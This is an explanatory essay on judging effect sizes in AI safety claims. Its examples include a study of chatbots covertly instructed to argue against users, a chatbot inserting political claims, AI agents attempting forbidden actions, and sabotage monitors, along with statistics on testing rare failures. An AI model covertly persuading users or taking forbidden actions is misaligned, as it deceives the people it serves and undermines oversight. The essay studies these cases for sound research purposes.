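# Safety measures and dangers that are real but too small to matter: judging effect size in AI safety arguments

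## How a safety claim can be right about direction and wrong about size

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Much of the writing in the field argues that some measure, such as a warning label or a change in how developers train a model, lowers a risk, or that some practice raises one. Such an argument can be correct and still leave out what a decision most depends on, the effect size, which is how much the measure changes an outcome. For example, the claim that a rule reduces accidents is true whether the rule prevents half of them or one in ten thousand.

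### One mechanism, two sizes

A chatbot that argues politics with its users can have effects of very different sizes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the fear that a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to steer what millions of people believe. They built a chatbot platform with the usual features of a commercial assistant, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to the platform. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For 1,106, the chatbot stayed the same. For 1,422, the researchers added a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own position on universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, briefly and at most once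 per conversation. The other 632 used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then, during the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against them.

One survey question asked about a payment of $1,500 a month. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers treated the answers as votes on a ballot proposal. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote 1 percentage point toward the chatbot's side, while the one open conversation moved it 21 points. On a three-question scale, the open conversation's effect was also larger, by about tenfold, at 0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.034 for covert argument (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread).

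Most of the covert group met the argument rarely or never. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it. This happened even though the researchers had picked a topic that touches on jobs and money, paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and partway through added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity explains only part of the gap between the covert and open effects. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for who had received a persuasive conversation, the covert effect doubled to 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open one. The third of participants whose habits offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third whose habits offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A likely reason is that the covert conversations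 contained little about basic income, a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open ones.

None of this contradicts the laboratory evidence that AI persuades very well. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. They traced the advantage largely to how much information an AI can deliver quickly; after coaching, the human experts could tie an AI that had to answer at human speed and length. These experiments measure persuasion once a persuasive conversation is under way. The effect on an electorate also depends on how often such conversations happen in ordinary use.

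### Path, sign, size and sufficiency

Someone who warns of a danger or recommends a safeguard may be making any of four claims:

1. A causal path exists from the measure or practice to the outcome.
2. The net effect has a given sign, so that the outcome gets better (or worse) once every path counts.
3. The effect has a given size.
4. That size is sufficient to act on, given the costs and the alternatives.

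Each claim in a safety argument needs evidence that the claim before it does not supply. In an invented example, a company runs AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and in 200 of every 10,000 runs an agent deletes a file that it should have kept. An engineer notices that agents sometimes lose track of their instructions during long tasks, and proposes a reminder that makes the agent reread the user's request before any deletion. The engineer argues that agents delete files because they forget, that rereading restores what they forgot, that the reminder therefore makes the agents safer, and that the company can now let them work on customers' files.

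The reminder can prevent bad deletions in the way the engineer describes. But suppose forgetting causes only 10 of the 200 bad deletions, and the reminder prevents half of those. The company then loses 195 files instead of 200, which is hardly a reason to open up the customers' files. The reminder could even increase the losses. If employees who used to check deletions by hand become less careful once it is in place, and let 8 more through, the total rises to 203, even though everything the engineer said about forgetting is still true.

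The argument gets from its first claim to its last because "safer" can describe one fewer deletion as well as 199 fewer. It leaves out the size of the effect, which is easy to miss because a critic can check every step of the mechanism and find no mistake.

We can judge the same four claims separately in the persuasion experiment. A path clearly exists, since in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The covert effect was in the direction people feared, and it was about 1 point on the ballot question. Whether that is enough to change the outcome depends on the contest. A 1-point shift would not change the result for a proposal with 60% support, but it could rescue one with 49.8%. Velez and colleagues note that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

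### Baselines, differences and samples

The baseline is the level of the outcome without the measure, here 200 bad deletions in 10,000 runs, or 2%. The reminder lowers the rate to 1.95%, which is an absolute difference of 0.05 percentage points (the unit of difference between two rates) and a relative difference of 2.5% of the baseline. Since the reminder stops half of the deletions caused by forgetting, the engineer could also truthfully report a 50% reduction in "instruction-loss deletions". All three figures describe the same five files. A relative difference means little without the baseline, because halving a rate of 2% saves 100 files in 10,000 runs, while halving a rate of 0.02% saves one.

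A measure's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the measure, including what other people would have done instead. Last month's figures are often a poor estimate of the counterfactual. If the company installs a better model in the same week as the reminder, deletions may fall from 200 to 150 even though the reminder caused almost none of the drop. If a colleague was about to add an undo button anyway, part of the benefit would have come without the reminder. Random assignment addresses the first problem by providing a comparison group that goes through the same weeks without the measure. In the persuasion experiment, two of the three groups had used an identical chatbot up to the final conversation, and at that point their opinions differed by only 0.009 standard deviations, close to the zero difference expected between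 groups treated alike.

Chance makes every estimate uncertain. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out at a stated level, usually 95%. A result is statistically significant if it would be unlikely were the true effect zero, which by convention means a probability (the p-value) below 0.05. Statistical significance does not measure how large the effect is.

A calculation with the reminder shows that the two have little to do with each other. Suppose the company gives the reminder to a random half of its runs and observes rates of exactly 2% without it and 1.95% with it. The standard error of the difference is its typical chance variation. With n runs in each half, it is √(0.02 × 0.98/n + 0.0195 × 0.9805/n), and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference.

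| Runs in each half | Reduction observed (points) | 95% confidence interval (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | −0.34 to 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.06 | below 0.000001 |

The reminder has the same small effect in every row. More runs only narrow the interval, until it no longer includes zero and the result becomes "highly significant". This matters more for AI than for most subjects because a developer can log a million agent runs far more easily than a psychologist can recruit a million people. In the first row, the result is nowhere near significant, but the interval reaches up to 0.44 points, more than a fifth of all bad deletions, so a test of that size could not tell a useless reminder from a fairly good one.

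Both situations occur in the covert arm of the persuasion experiment. On the three-question scale, the effect was small but statistically significant on a one-sided test, which counts only movement in the predicted direction. Its 95% interval ran from just under zero to 0.069 standard deviations. On the ballot question, the estimate was 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with one that would decide many elections. For the open conversation, the interval was 16.9 to 24.9 points, which puts both the direction and the rough size beyond reasonable doubt.

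### A century of the same complaint

Scientists have complained about this confusion for as long as significance tests have been in common use. An early complaint came from the psychologist Edwin Boring (1919), who observed in *Mathematical vs. Scientific Significance* that differences repeatedly came out as significant by the formulas when an experienced researcher did not believe in them. He was mainly concerned with unrepresentative samples, which no formula can repair, but one of his examples is about size. In it, a measured curve departs from the theoretical one by an amount that chance would produce only 2 times in 100, yet the two look practically the same when plotted together. The psychologist David Lykken made the point more harshly in a 1968 paper. Lykken (1984) summarised the argument: a statistically significant finding that confirms a predicted direction is usually "an insignificant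 event", and what counts is whether others can replicate it.

McCloskey and Ziliak (1996), in *The Standard Error of Regressions*, reviewed 182 papers that the *American Economic Review* published in the 1980s, and Ziliak and McCloskey (2004), in *Size Matters*, added 137 from the 1990s. By their count, the share of papers that failed to distinguish statistical from economic significance rose from 70% to 82%. Other economists have disputed these figures, arguing that they rest on misreadings of the papers. It would be unwise to rely on the exact percentages, but the distinction does not depend on them.

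Ziliak and McCloskey also use the term "sign econometrics" for the habit of reporting whether a coefficient is positive or negative and ignoring its size. In their example, about the demand for insulin, one precise estimate might be that a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by 0.1%, and another that it cuts them by 4%. Both have the expected sign, so either would count as a success for the theory that patients respond to price, although anyone setting the price of insulin would see the first effect as close to zero and the second as a catastrophe.

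Claims about saving energy can also be right about direction and wrong about size. In *Sustainable Energy*, the physicist David MacKay, who became chief scientific adviser to the United Kingdom's energy department, asked for "numbers, not adjectives". Campaigners called Britain's renewable resources "huge", but its consumption was also huge, and the word didn't show how the two compared. MacKay therefore put everything into one unit, kilowatt-hours (kWh) per person per day. Unplugging an idle phone charger saves 0.01 kWh a day, which an average car uses in one second of driving. The average European uses 125 kWh a day. MacKay didn't object to unplugging chargers, but he did object to the slogan "every little helps", because if everyone does a little, "we'll achieve only a little." He also objected to lists of ten things you can do that place the charger alongside the thermostat, where each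 degree takes about 10% off the heating bill.

### "Directionally correct" and "negligible"

The charger argument is true, but people also defend false claims by calling them "directionally correct", meaning that they overshoot the facts but err on the side the speaker favours. *Malicious Streetlight Effects Vs. "Directional Correctness"*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the misuse of statistics, gives the example of a drug that raises cancer survival by 5% in rats and that its promoters call a cure for cancer. Someone who says only that the drug helps rats is right about the direction and can add the missing number, but someone who says it cures cancer has already asserted the wrong size and should withdraw the claim.

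The same post describes the reverse trick, which is to refute a similar claim and then act as if the original had been refuted. Anyone who cited the 1-point result as proof that AI persuasion is harmless would be doing this. That result concerns covert remarks in everyday chats, so it doesn't refute the 21-point result from an open conversation.

Warnings need effect sizes as much as reassurances do. "Chatbots can change votes" and "the reminder makes agents safer" both leave out the size of the effect. Calling an effect negligible without giving its size has the same problem, because the claim that an effect is too small to matter also needs evidence. Ziliak and McCloskey recount a nineteenth-century dispute over this in economics. William Stanley Jevons had dismissed a difference of 3 or 4% in the volume of commercial bills, and Francis Edgeworth answered in 1885 that a difference of 3%,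 or much less, may well be important for scientific purposes.

Sometimes an upper limit is enough to show that an effect is small. Unplugging a charger cannot save more than the charger uses, and the reminder cannot prevent more than the 10 deletions that come from forgetting. Nobody has such a limit for covert persuasion. The interval on the ballot question extends to 3.7 points, and the effect outside the experiment could be larger or smaller than the one measured. An unfamiliar issue and being paid to use the chatbot probably made people easier to reach and persuade than they would be in a heated election. But the hidden instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to persuade, as a determined company might.

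Writers on AI persuasion disagree about how much to infer from the lack of visible effects outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its results ought to be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, more cautiously suggests that turning an ability to persuade into real influence may be hard. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that the laboratory advantage carries over to the world, but stresses that it is hard to know how persuasive present systems are. The lack of visible results is some evidence against an enormous effect but much weaker evidence against a small one, since a shift of 1 point across an electorate is well inside the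 margin of error of an ordinary opinion poll.

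## Turn the argument into a claim with a number

A safety argument leaves out size if making the effect a hundred times smaller would not make any of its sentences false. "Monitoring reduces the risk of sabotage", "publishing this helps attackers" and "secrecy undermines trust" would all stay true, because their verbs give only a direction. The University of California San Diego tells its staff to "Be a Human Firewall" against malicious emails, which would be equally good advice whether alert staff stopped nine attacks in ten or one in a thousand. "The monitor cuts sabotage by 40%" is better, because it would be false if the true figure were 0.4%, but it still doesn't give a baseline or a time period.

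### A hundred times as many birds

People often fail to ask for the missing number, and sometimes they barely respond to it when they have it. The best-known evidence comes from research Exxon commissioned after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to examine contingent valuation, which puts a price on environmental damage by asking people what they would pay to prevent it. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked 1,205 shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls about waterfowl that died in ponds of waste oil. The shoppers gave the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with wire netting. Each shopper received one of three versions at random, in which the netting would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25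 in all three groups.

These averages are noisy because a few people named very large sums. The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −$21 to $37 for the difference between the largest and smallest programmes. Even at the top of that range, people would pay less than 50% more for a hundred times as many birds.

Psychologists and economists call this scope insensitivity, and they disagree about how common it is. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) lists more than 30 experiments in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good, and the group valuing the larger amount offered significantly more. Carson blames most of the exceptions on small samples, unclear descriptions and hurried settings such as shopping malls. Carson also corrects a popular claim, repeated in the essay *Scope Insensitivity*, that Toronto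 residents would pay "little more" to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than those in one region. The graph behind the claim shows a difference of 50%, by Carson's reading.

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Carson's 30 experiments refute the idea that people ignore size altogether, but they do not show that people respond to it enough. As Carson points out, the test does not specify how large the difference should be. A household with a limited budget might sensibly offer much less than a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many birds. An increase of 10% is harder to defend, and Carson accepts that the bird survey is evidence of insensitivity, within the limits of a mall survey. The question is still open for surveys of this kind. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked about oil spills of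 four sizes in Arctic Norway, and their main analysis gave an ambiguous answer.

One possible reason for the flat answers is that people judge by proportions. The bird questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route. Someone judging by those percentages would have considered all three losses small.

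Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, tested this with questions about saving lives. They asked 54 students about two programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and one in a camp of 250,000. Nearly all the students understood that the programmes would save the same number, yet 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger. In a second study, 162 students rated a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. They rated it more beneficial in a small camp, where it met a further 45% of the need, than in a large one, where it met 2%.

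Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both studies with 4,799 participants in total. The second study replicated twice. The first failed to replicate three times, and people leaned slightly towards the larger camp. So proportions can distort judgement, but don't always. The second study's result may have been more reliable because the study gave the percentages for every camp.

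Presenting a number differently can also correct the distortion. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe an experiment on how people perceive death tolls in wars. When participants saw the total for each war, the perceived magnitude grew as the death toll to the power 0.32, so a war with a hundred times the deaths seemed only about four times as bad. When they saw the same losses as deaths per day, the exponent was 0.99, so the perceived magnitude was almost exactly proportional to the number of deaths.

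### Writing the sentence

The first step in turning an argument into a claim about size is to name the final outcome, the baseline, the counterfactual, the population, the period and the unit. The second is to write one sentence that contains all six, with a blank for the number.

Suppose the company whose agents wrongly delete 200 files in every 10,000 runs can restore 150 of them from backups. It is considering a monitor, a second AI model that checks each deletion and blocks suspicious ones. In another invented case, researchers have found a flaw in a widely used program, and a colleague objects that publishing it will help attackers.

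| | "We should add a monitor" | "Publishing this will help attackers" |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | Files lost for good | Break-ins that use the flaw |
| Baseline | 50 in 10,000 runs | 30 a year, by attackers who already know the flaw |
| Counterfactual | Staff go on restoring files from backups | The researchers tell only the program's maker, and others may find the flaw anyway |
| Population | All of the company's agent runs | All organisations that use the program |
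| Period | The next six months | The year after publication |
| Unit | Files per 10,000 runs | Break-ins per year |

The first claim becomes "Over the next six months, a monitor on every agent run will lower the number of files lost for good from 50 per 10,000 runs with backups alone to ___." The second becomes "In the year after publication, attackers will use this flaw for ___ break-ins across all organisations that run the program, compared with 30 if the researchers tell only its maker."

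Choosing the final outcome usually changes the argument most. If the monitor blocks half of the bad deletions, its designer can truthfully report that it stops 100 in every 10,000 runs. But the company could still permanently lose anywhere from 0 to 50 files in those runs. It loses 50 if the staff would have restored all 100 of the protected files anyway, and none if those 100 include every file that nobody would have noticed was missing in time to restore it.

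The period and the counterfactual matter more in the second claim. Publication may help attackers in the first weeks, before organisations have updated their software, but hinder them later because more organisations know to update. If another team is about to publish the same flaw, keeping quiet only delays disclosure until then. The number in the blank could therefore be below 30. Someone who writes that publication "will help attackers" rules this out without giving an argument.

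### What phishing training achieved at one hospital system

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake ones and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, measured what these lessons achieved at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The study covered 19,789 employees, who each received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. It used ten different emails in total.

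The hospital randomly assigned every employee to one of five groups for the whole study. Members of the control group who clicked on a fake email saw only an error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked saw a training page, which was either static text or interactive questions, and either general or about the email that had just fooled them. The full claim is: "Over eight months, showing employees a training page instead of an error page when they click on a fake email will lower the share who click from 13.8% to ___." The 13.8% is the control group's average across the ten emails.

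The answer is about 12.0%. Ho and colleagues report this as "a 1.7% lower failure rate", which sounds like a relative reduction but is a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The paper contains several figures that are easy to confuse:

| Figure in the paper | What it compares | Kind of figure | Random assignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% lower | Training groups with the control group, averaged over ten emails | Absolute, in percentage points | Yes |
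| 9.5% less likely | Training groups with the control group, in a statistical model | Relative, in odds | Yes |
| 19% lower | People who had finished an interactive lesson with people who had opened one but not finished | Relative, in odds | No |
| 1.8% to 30.8% | The least and most successful emails | Absolute click rates | Not applicable |

The 9.5% comes from an odds ratio of 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). The odds of clicking are the probability of clicking divided by the probability of not clicking. At a click rate of 13.8%, the odds are 0.160. Multiplying by 0.905 gives 0.145, which corresponds to a click rate of 12.7%, or 1.1 points lower. Ho and colleagues present the 9.5% and the 1.7 points as the same result in two units, but the two don't quite match. The 1.7 is a plain average over the ten emails, while the statistical model adjusts for other differences and leaves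 out the first month, when nobody had been trained. By either measure, the training lowered the click rate by one to two points.

A vendor could make this sound far better, without saying anything false, by citing only the results for one email about a compromised login account. On that email, 3.4% of the control group clicked, compared with about 1.1% of the training groups, a reduction of two thirds, or 2.3 points. On an email about vacation policy, 31.0% of the control group clicked, and one of the training groups did slightly worse, at 32.0%.

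The choice of email mattered much more than the training. Across all employees, 1.8% clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password and 30.8% clicked on an email about the vacation policy, a gap about 17 times as large as the average effect of training. A before-and-after comparison can therefore mislead. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see its click rate fall from 31% to 2% even if it had trained nobody. Ho and colleagues suspect that such changes explain some of the better results in earlier studies that had no control group.

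Another explanation is that hardly anyone read the lessons. In a typical round only about 10% of employees clicked, so the other 90% received no training that month. Of those who clicked, between 37% and 51% closed the page at once, depending on the type of lesson. More than three quarters of visits lasted under a minute, and people completed only 24% of the lessons. Volunteers in laboratory studies often spent several minutes on the material, and 15 minutes in one study. The laboratory results may well be correct about what attentive people learn, but an employer that sends these emails needs to know what its staff will learn, including the many who close the page.

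Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a phishing email later than employees who opened one and left (odds ratio 0.809, interval 0.730 to 0.896). This doesn't establish that the training works or that the hospital should make everyone finish it. The hospital randomly chose who was offered a lesson, but employees decided for themselves whether to complete it, and those who finished may have been more careful readers of email to begin with.

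Ho and colleagues give a reason to think that the interactive lesson itself helped. If the explanation were that careful people both finish lessons and avoid phishing, people who finished the static lessons should have done better too, and they did not (odds ratio 1.059, interval 0.978 to 1.146). This is fair evidence but not conclusive, because finishing an interactive lesson took more persistence. People completed 33% of the general static lessons but only 16% of the general interactive ones, so the interactive group may have been more strongly self-selected. The researchers leave the question open. An experiment could settle it by randomly requiring some employees to finish, although people forced to finish a lesson may learn less than those who choose to.

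Even if the lesson caused the whole 19% reduction in odds and had the same effect on everyone, the gain would be modest. The training groups' average click rate would fall from 12.0% to about 10.0%, a further drop of 2 percentage points.

### From one employee to the whole organisation

The hospital is mainly concerned about an attacker getting in, and for some attacks a single click is enough. For those attacks, what matters is the chance that at least one employee clicks, rather than the chance that a given employee does, and the same training has a very different effect on it.

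Suppose training lowers each employee's chance of clicking from 10% to 8.3%, the 1.7-point reduction. If an attacker emails *n* people and each clicks independently with probability *p*, the chance that nobody clicks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one click is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| People targeted | At least one click, untrained | At least one click, trained | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
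| 1 | 10% | 8.3% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 65% | 58% | 7 |
| 30 | 96% | 93% | 3 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 99.98% | 0.01 |

The training makes more than a 1.7-point difference against an attacker who targets ten people, which is close to the number at which it helps most. It makes almost no difference if the attacker targets a hundred, because someone will click anyway.

Large organisations are usually nearer the second case. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month, and roughly 15,000 potentially malicious ones could get past its filters. If people clicked on those at the assumed rates, there would be 1,500 clicks a month without training and 1,245 with it. Training would still leave some clicks every month, but 255 fewer. If each click takes a technician an hour to deal with, the training would save 255 hours a month, which might cover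 its cost. Whether the effect is trivial depends on whether the damage comes from the first click or builds up with every click.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to click, that training helps everyone equally, and that clicks are independent. The experiment gives good reason to doubt independence, since a convincing email raises everyone's chance of clicking at once. Suppose that half of all attacks use a weak email that 2% of people click on, and half use a strong one that 18% click on. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one click among ten people is 52% instead of 65%. With a hundred targets, it is 93% instead of nearly 100%, and training that cuts both click rates by 17% lowers it by almost 3 percentage points. The formula therefore somewhat understates how much training helps against a large attack.

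It also leaves out what people do besides clicking. An employee who reports a suspicious email quickly may let the security team delete it before others open it, so emailing a hundred people instead of one also makes the attacker more likely to be caught. Ho and colleagues did not measure whether training made people report faster, or how many of those who clicked would have gone on to type in a password, which many attacks need to do any damage.

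## Decide how small is too small to matter

The phishing training at UC San Diego Health lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points. To decide whether that is worth having, the hospital needs to set the smallest effect that matters, meaning the smallest reduction that would change its decision. It should do this before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a supporter of the training can choose 1 point afterwards and an opponent can choose 3, and each can cite the same study as proof.

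### Costs, decisions, perception and convention

The most direct method is to compare the cost of a measure with the loss it might prevent. Suppose a company spends $5 million a year on a safeguard against an accident that would cost it $10 billion. The safeguard breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the accident by 5 million ÷ 10 billion = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. If it lowers the probability by less than that, it costs more than it saves on average.

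The baseline shows whether a reduction of that size is possible. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, the safeguard has to remove a twentieth of the risk, which is plausible. If the chance is 0.04%, even a perfect safeguard would not pay for itself. Break-even is only a minimum. If the company could spend the same $5 million on another measure that lowers the probability by 0.2 points, and can afford only one of the two, the safeguard has to lower it by more than 0.2 points. But a company that the accident would bankrupt might sensibly pay more than the average saving, as people do when they insure a house. And if the loss is human extinction, the break-even effect is so tiny that the calculation raises other problems.

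Another method is to ask the people who will use a study which results would change their minds. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put this question to 77 forecasters and biology experts about a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. If a repeat of the trial found that AI raised beginners' success from 5% to 25%, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%. At $1 trillion in damage, the extra 0.4 points amount to an expected loss of $4 billion for that year, so an effect well below 20 points would probably still matter to a government. The forecasters may have taken the imagined result partly as a sign that AI had improved in other ways, in which case the help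 to beginners would account for only part of the $4 billion.

For outcomes that people experience directly, researchers can look for the smallest change people notice. Medical researchers do this with pain scales by finding how many points a score has to fall before patients say they feel a little better. The same method could work for how helpful a chatbot seems to its users, but it fails for rare accidents. Lowering the yearly chance of an accident by 0.05 percentage points prevents one accident every 2,000 years on average. Nobody at the company would ever notice that reduction, although it is enough to cover the cost of the safeguard.

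Many researchers instead rely on convention. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large when nothing better was available. By these labels, the open conversation in the persuasion experiment had a small effect (0.36 standard deviations), although it moved answers to the ballot question by 21 points.

The labels work no better for rates, where researchers apply the same cut-offs to a measure called Cohen's *h*. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six AI models as agents under different standing instructions. Between the worst and best instructions, the share of runs with an attempted forbidden action fell from 26% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 79% to 50% for DeepSeek V3.2. Both changes have an *h* of 0.62, which makes them "medium", although Claude's attempts fell by four fifths and DeepSeek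 still made them in half its runs. Cutting the rate of a disaster from 1% to 0.1% would prevent nine in ten, but the *h* is only 0.14, too low to count even as "small".

### Testing whether an effect is too small

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the effect is zero. If the data don't justify rejecting that assumption, the effect may be tiny, or the study may have been too small to detect it. An equivalence test instead starts from the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter, so researchers need evidence to conclude that it is too small.

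The reminder that makes an AI agent reread its instructions before deleting a file can serve as an example. It slows every run, so suppose the company wants it only if it saves at least 20 files in every 10,000 runs, or 0.2 points. An increase in losses of 0.2 points would matter too. With 100,000 runs in each half, the company observes a reduction of 0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.062. The test then has four steps:

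1. Set the bounds in advance, here a reduction of 0.2 points and an increase of 0.2 points.
2. Assume that the reminder really reduces losses by 0.2 points. The observed reduction is 0.15 points short of that, or 2.4 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).
3. Assume that the reminder really increases losses by 0.2 points. The observation is now 0.25 points away, or 4.0 standard errors (p = 0.00003).
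4. If both p-values are below 0.05, conclude that the true effect lies between the bounds.

Statisticians call this procedure "two one-sided tests". A quicker way to get the same answer is to calculate the 90% confidence interval and check whether all of it lies between the bounds. Here it runs from −0.05 to 0.15 points, so the reminder is too weak to be worth the delay. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side. The chance of wrongly declaring an effect too small is still at most 5%, because the true effect cannot lie beyond both bounds at once.

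Significance and importance can therefore combine in four ways. The table illustrates these with the reminder and an undo button that halves the 2% loss rate. Each entry gives the reduction in percentage points, with its 90% interval in brackets.

| | Whole interval within 0.2 points of zero | Interval extends beyond 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| **Statistically significant** | Reminder, 1,000,000 runs in each half: 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08). It works, but too weakly to matter. | Undo button, 10,000 runs in each half: 1.0 (0.7 to 1.3). It works, and well enough to matter. |
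| **Not significant** | Reminder, 100,000 runs in each half: 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.15). It may or may not work, but the effect is too small to matter. | Reminder, 10,000 runs in each half: 0.05 (−0.27 to 0.37). It could be useful, useless or harmful. |

People often read a result from the bottom right of the table as if it came from the bottom left. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, novices who completed a hacking challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the true effect is near that size, it matters a good deal to anyone defending a network.

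Cartagena and Teixeira also tested whether software that blocks forbidden actions discourages AI models from attempting them. The rates with and without blocking differed by at most 4.5 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. They conclude in their introduction that models attempt forbidden actions "at the same rate" either way. But with about 252 runs in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points. They are more careful in the results section, where they accept that a smaller deterrent effect may exist.

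The result of an equivalence test also depends heavily on the bounds. In the persuasion experiment, eight weeks of covert argument moved the ballot question by 1 point, with a 90% interval of about −1.2 to 3.3. That interval fits within bounds of 5 points either way, so by that standard the effect is too small to matter. But it extends past bounds of 2 points, which a close race might call for, and the test is then inconclusive.

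### How many cases a study needs

Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two rates at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases they need in each group is about

n ≈ 15.7 p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the baseline rate and d is the smallest effect that matters, both written as fractions. The 15.7 comes from the standard error of the difference, which is about √(2p(1 − p)/n). A result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For results to pass that line 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So d must equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8², or about 15.7, times p(1 − p)/d².

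Suppose a model misbehaves in 22% of test cases, and its developer wants to detect a change of 2 points. The formula gives 15.7 × 0.22 × 0.78 / 0.02², or about 6,700 cases in each group. Because d is squared, detecting a 1-point change takes four times as many, about 27,000. To show instead that any change is smaller than 2 points, an equivalence test needs about 7,350 cases in each group for 80% power, even if the true effect is zero.

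Rare failures need far larger samples. If the change is large compared with the baseline, p should be the average of the two rates. If a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 runs is halved, p is 0.000075 and d is 0.00005, so each group needs about 470,000 runs. An AI developer may be able to log that many, but nobody could run the equivalent study for the $10 billion accident. Detecting a reduction of 0.05 points from a baseline of 1% a year by counting accidents would take about 600,000 companies in each group, all observed for a year, even though a reduction that small can be large enough to pay for itself.

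A test can find no failures even when the true failure rate, p, is above zero. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Because 3/n is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for p, 3,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true rate of one in 1,000. To show at the same confidence level that failures happen less than once in a million runs, a developer needs about 3 million runs without one.

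The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, and tests of AI models often break that assumption. Cartagena and Teixeira gave Claude 648 legitimate tasks, and it never attempted a forbidden action. By the rule, the true rate is below 0.46%, or about 1 in 216. But the 648 runs came from only 12 scenarios, which the researchers repeated with different settings. In the worst case, where every run of a scenario gives the same result, the effective sample size is 12 and the upper limit is 22%. Only adding more scenarios would then lower that limit.

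### When missing an effect costs more than a false alarm

Researchers who study AI misuse call the extra ability that a model gives a person "uplift". Because the word has several meanings, some of which include ordinary gains at work, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual instead. Harmful capability uplift is how much more damage a malicious user can do with a model than with search engines and other existing tools.

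Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose that every study compare people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure is the ratio U, performance with the model divided by performance without it. They argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so studies should have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, for which they suggest U = 5 as an example. If a study finds no significant effect, they ask for an equivalence test before anyone claims the model is safe.

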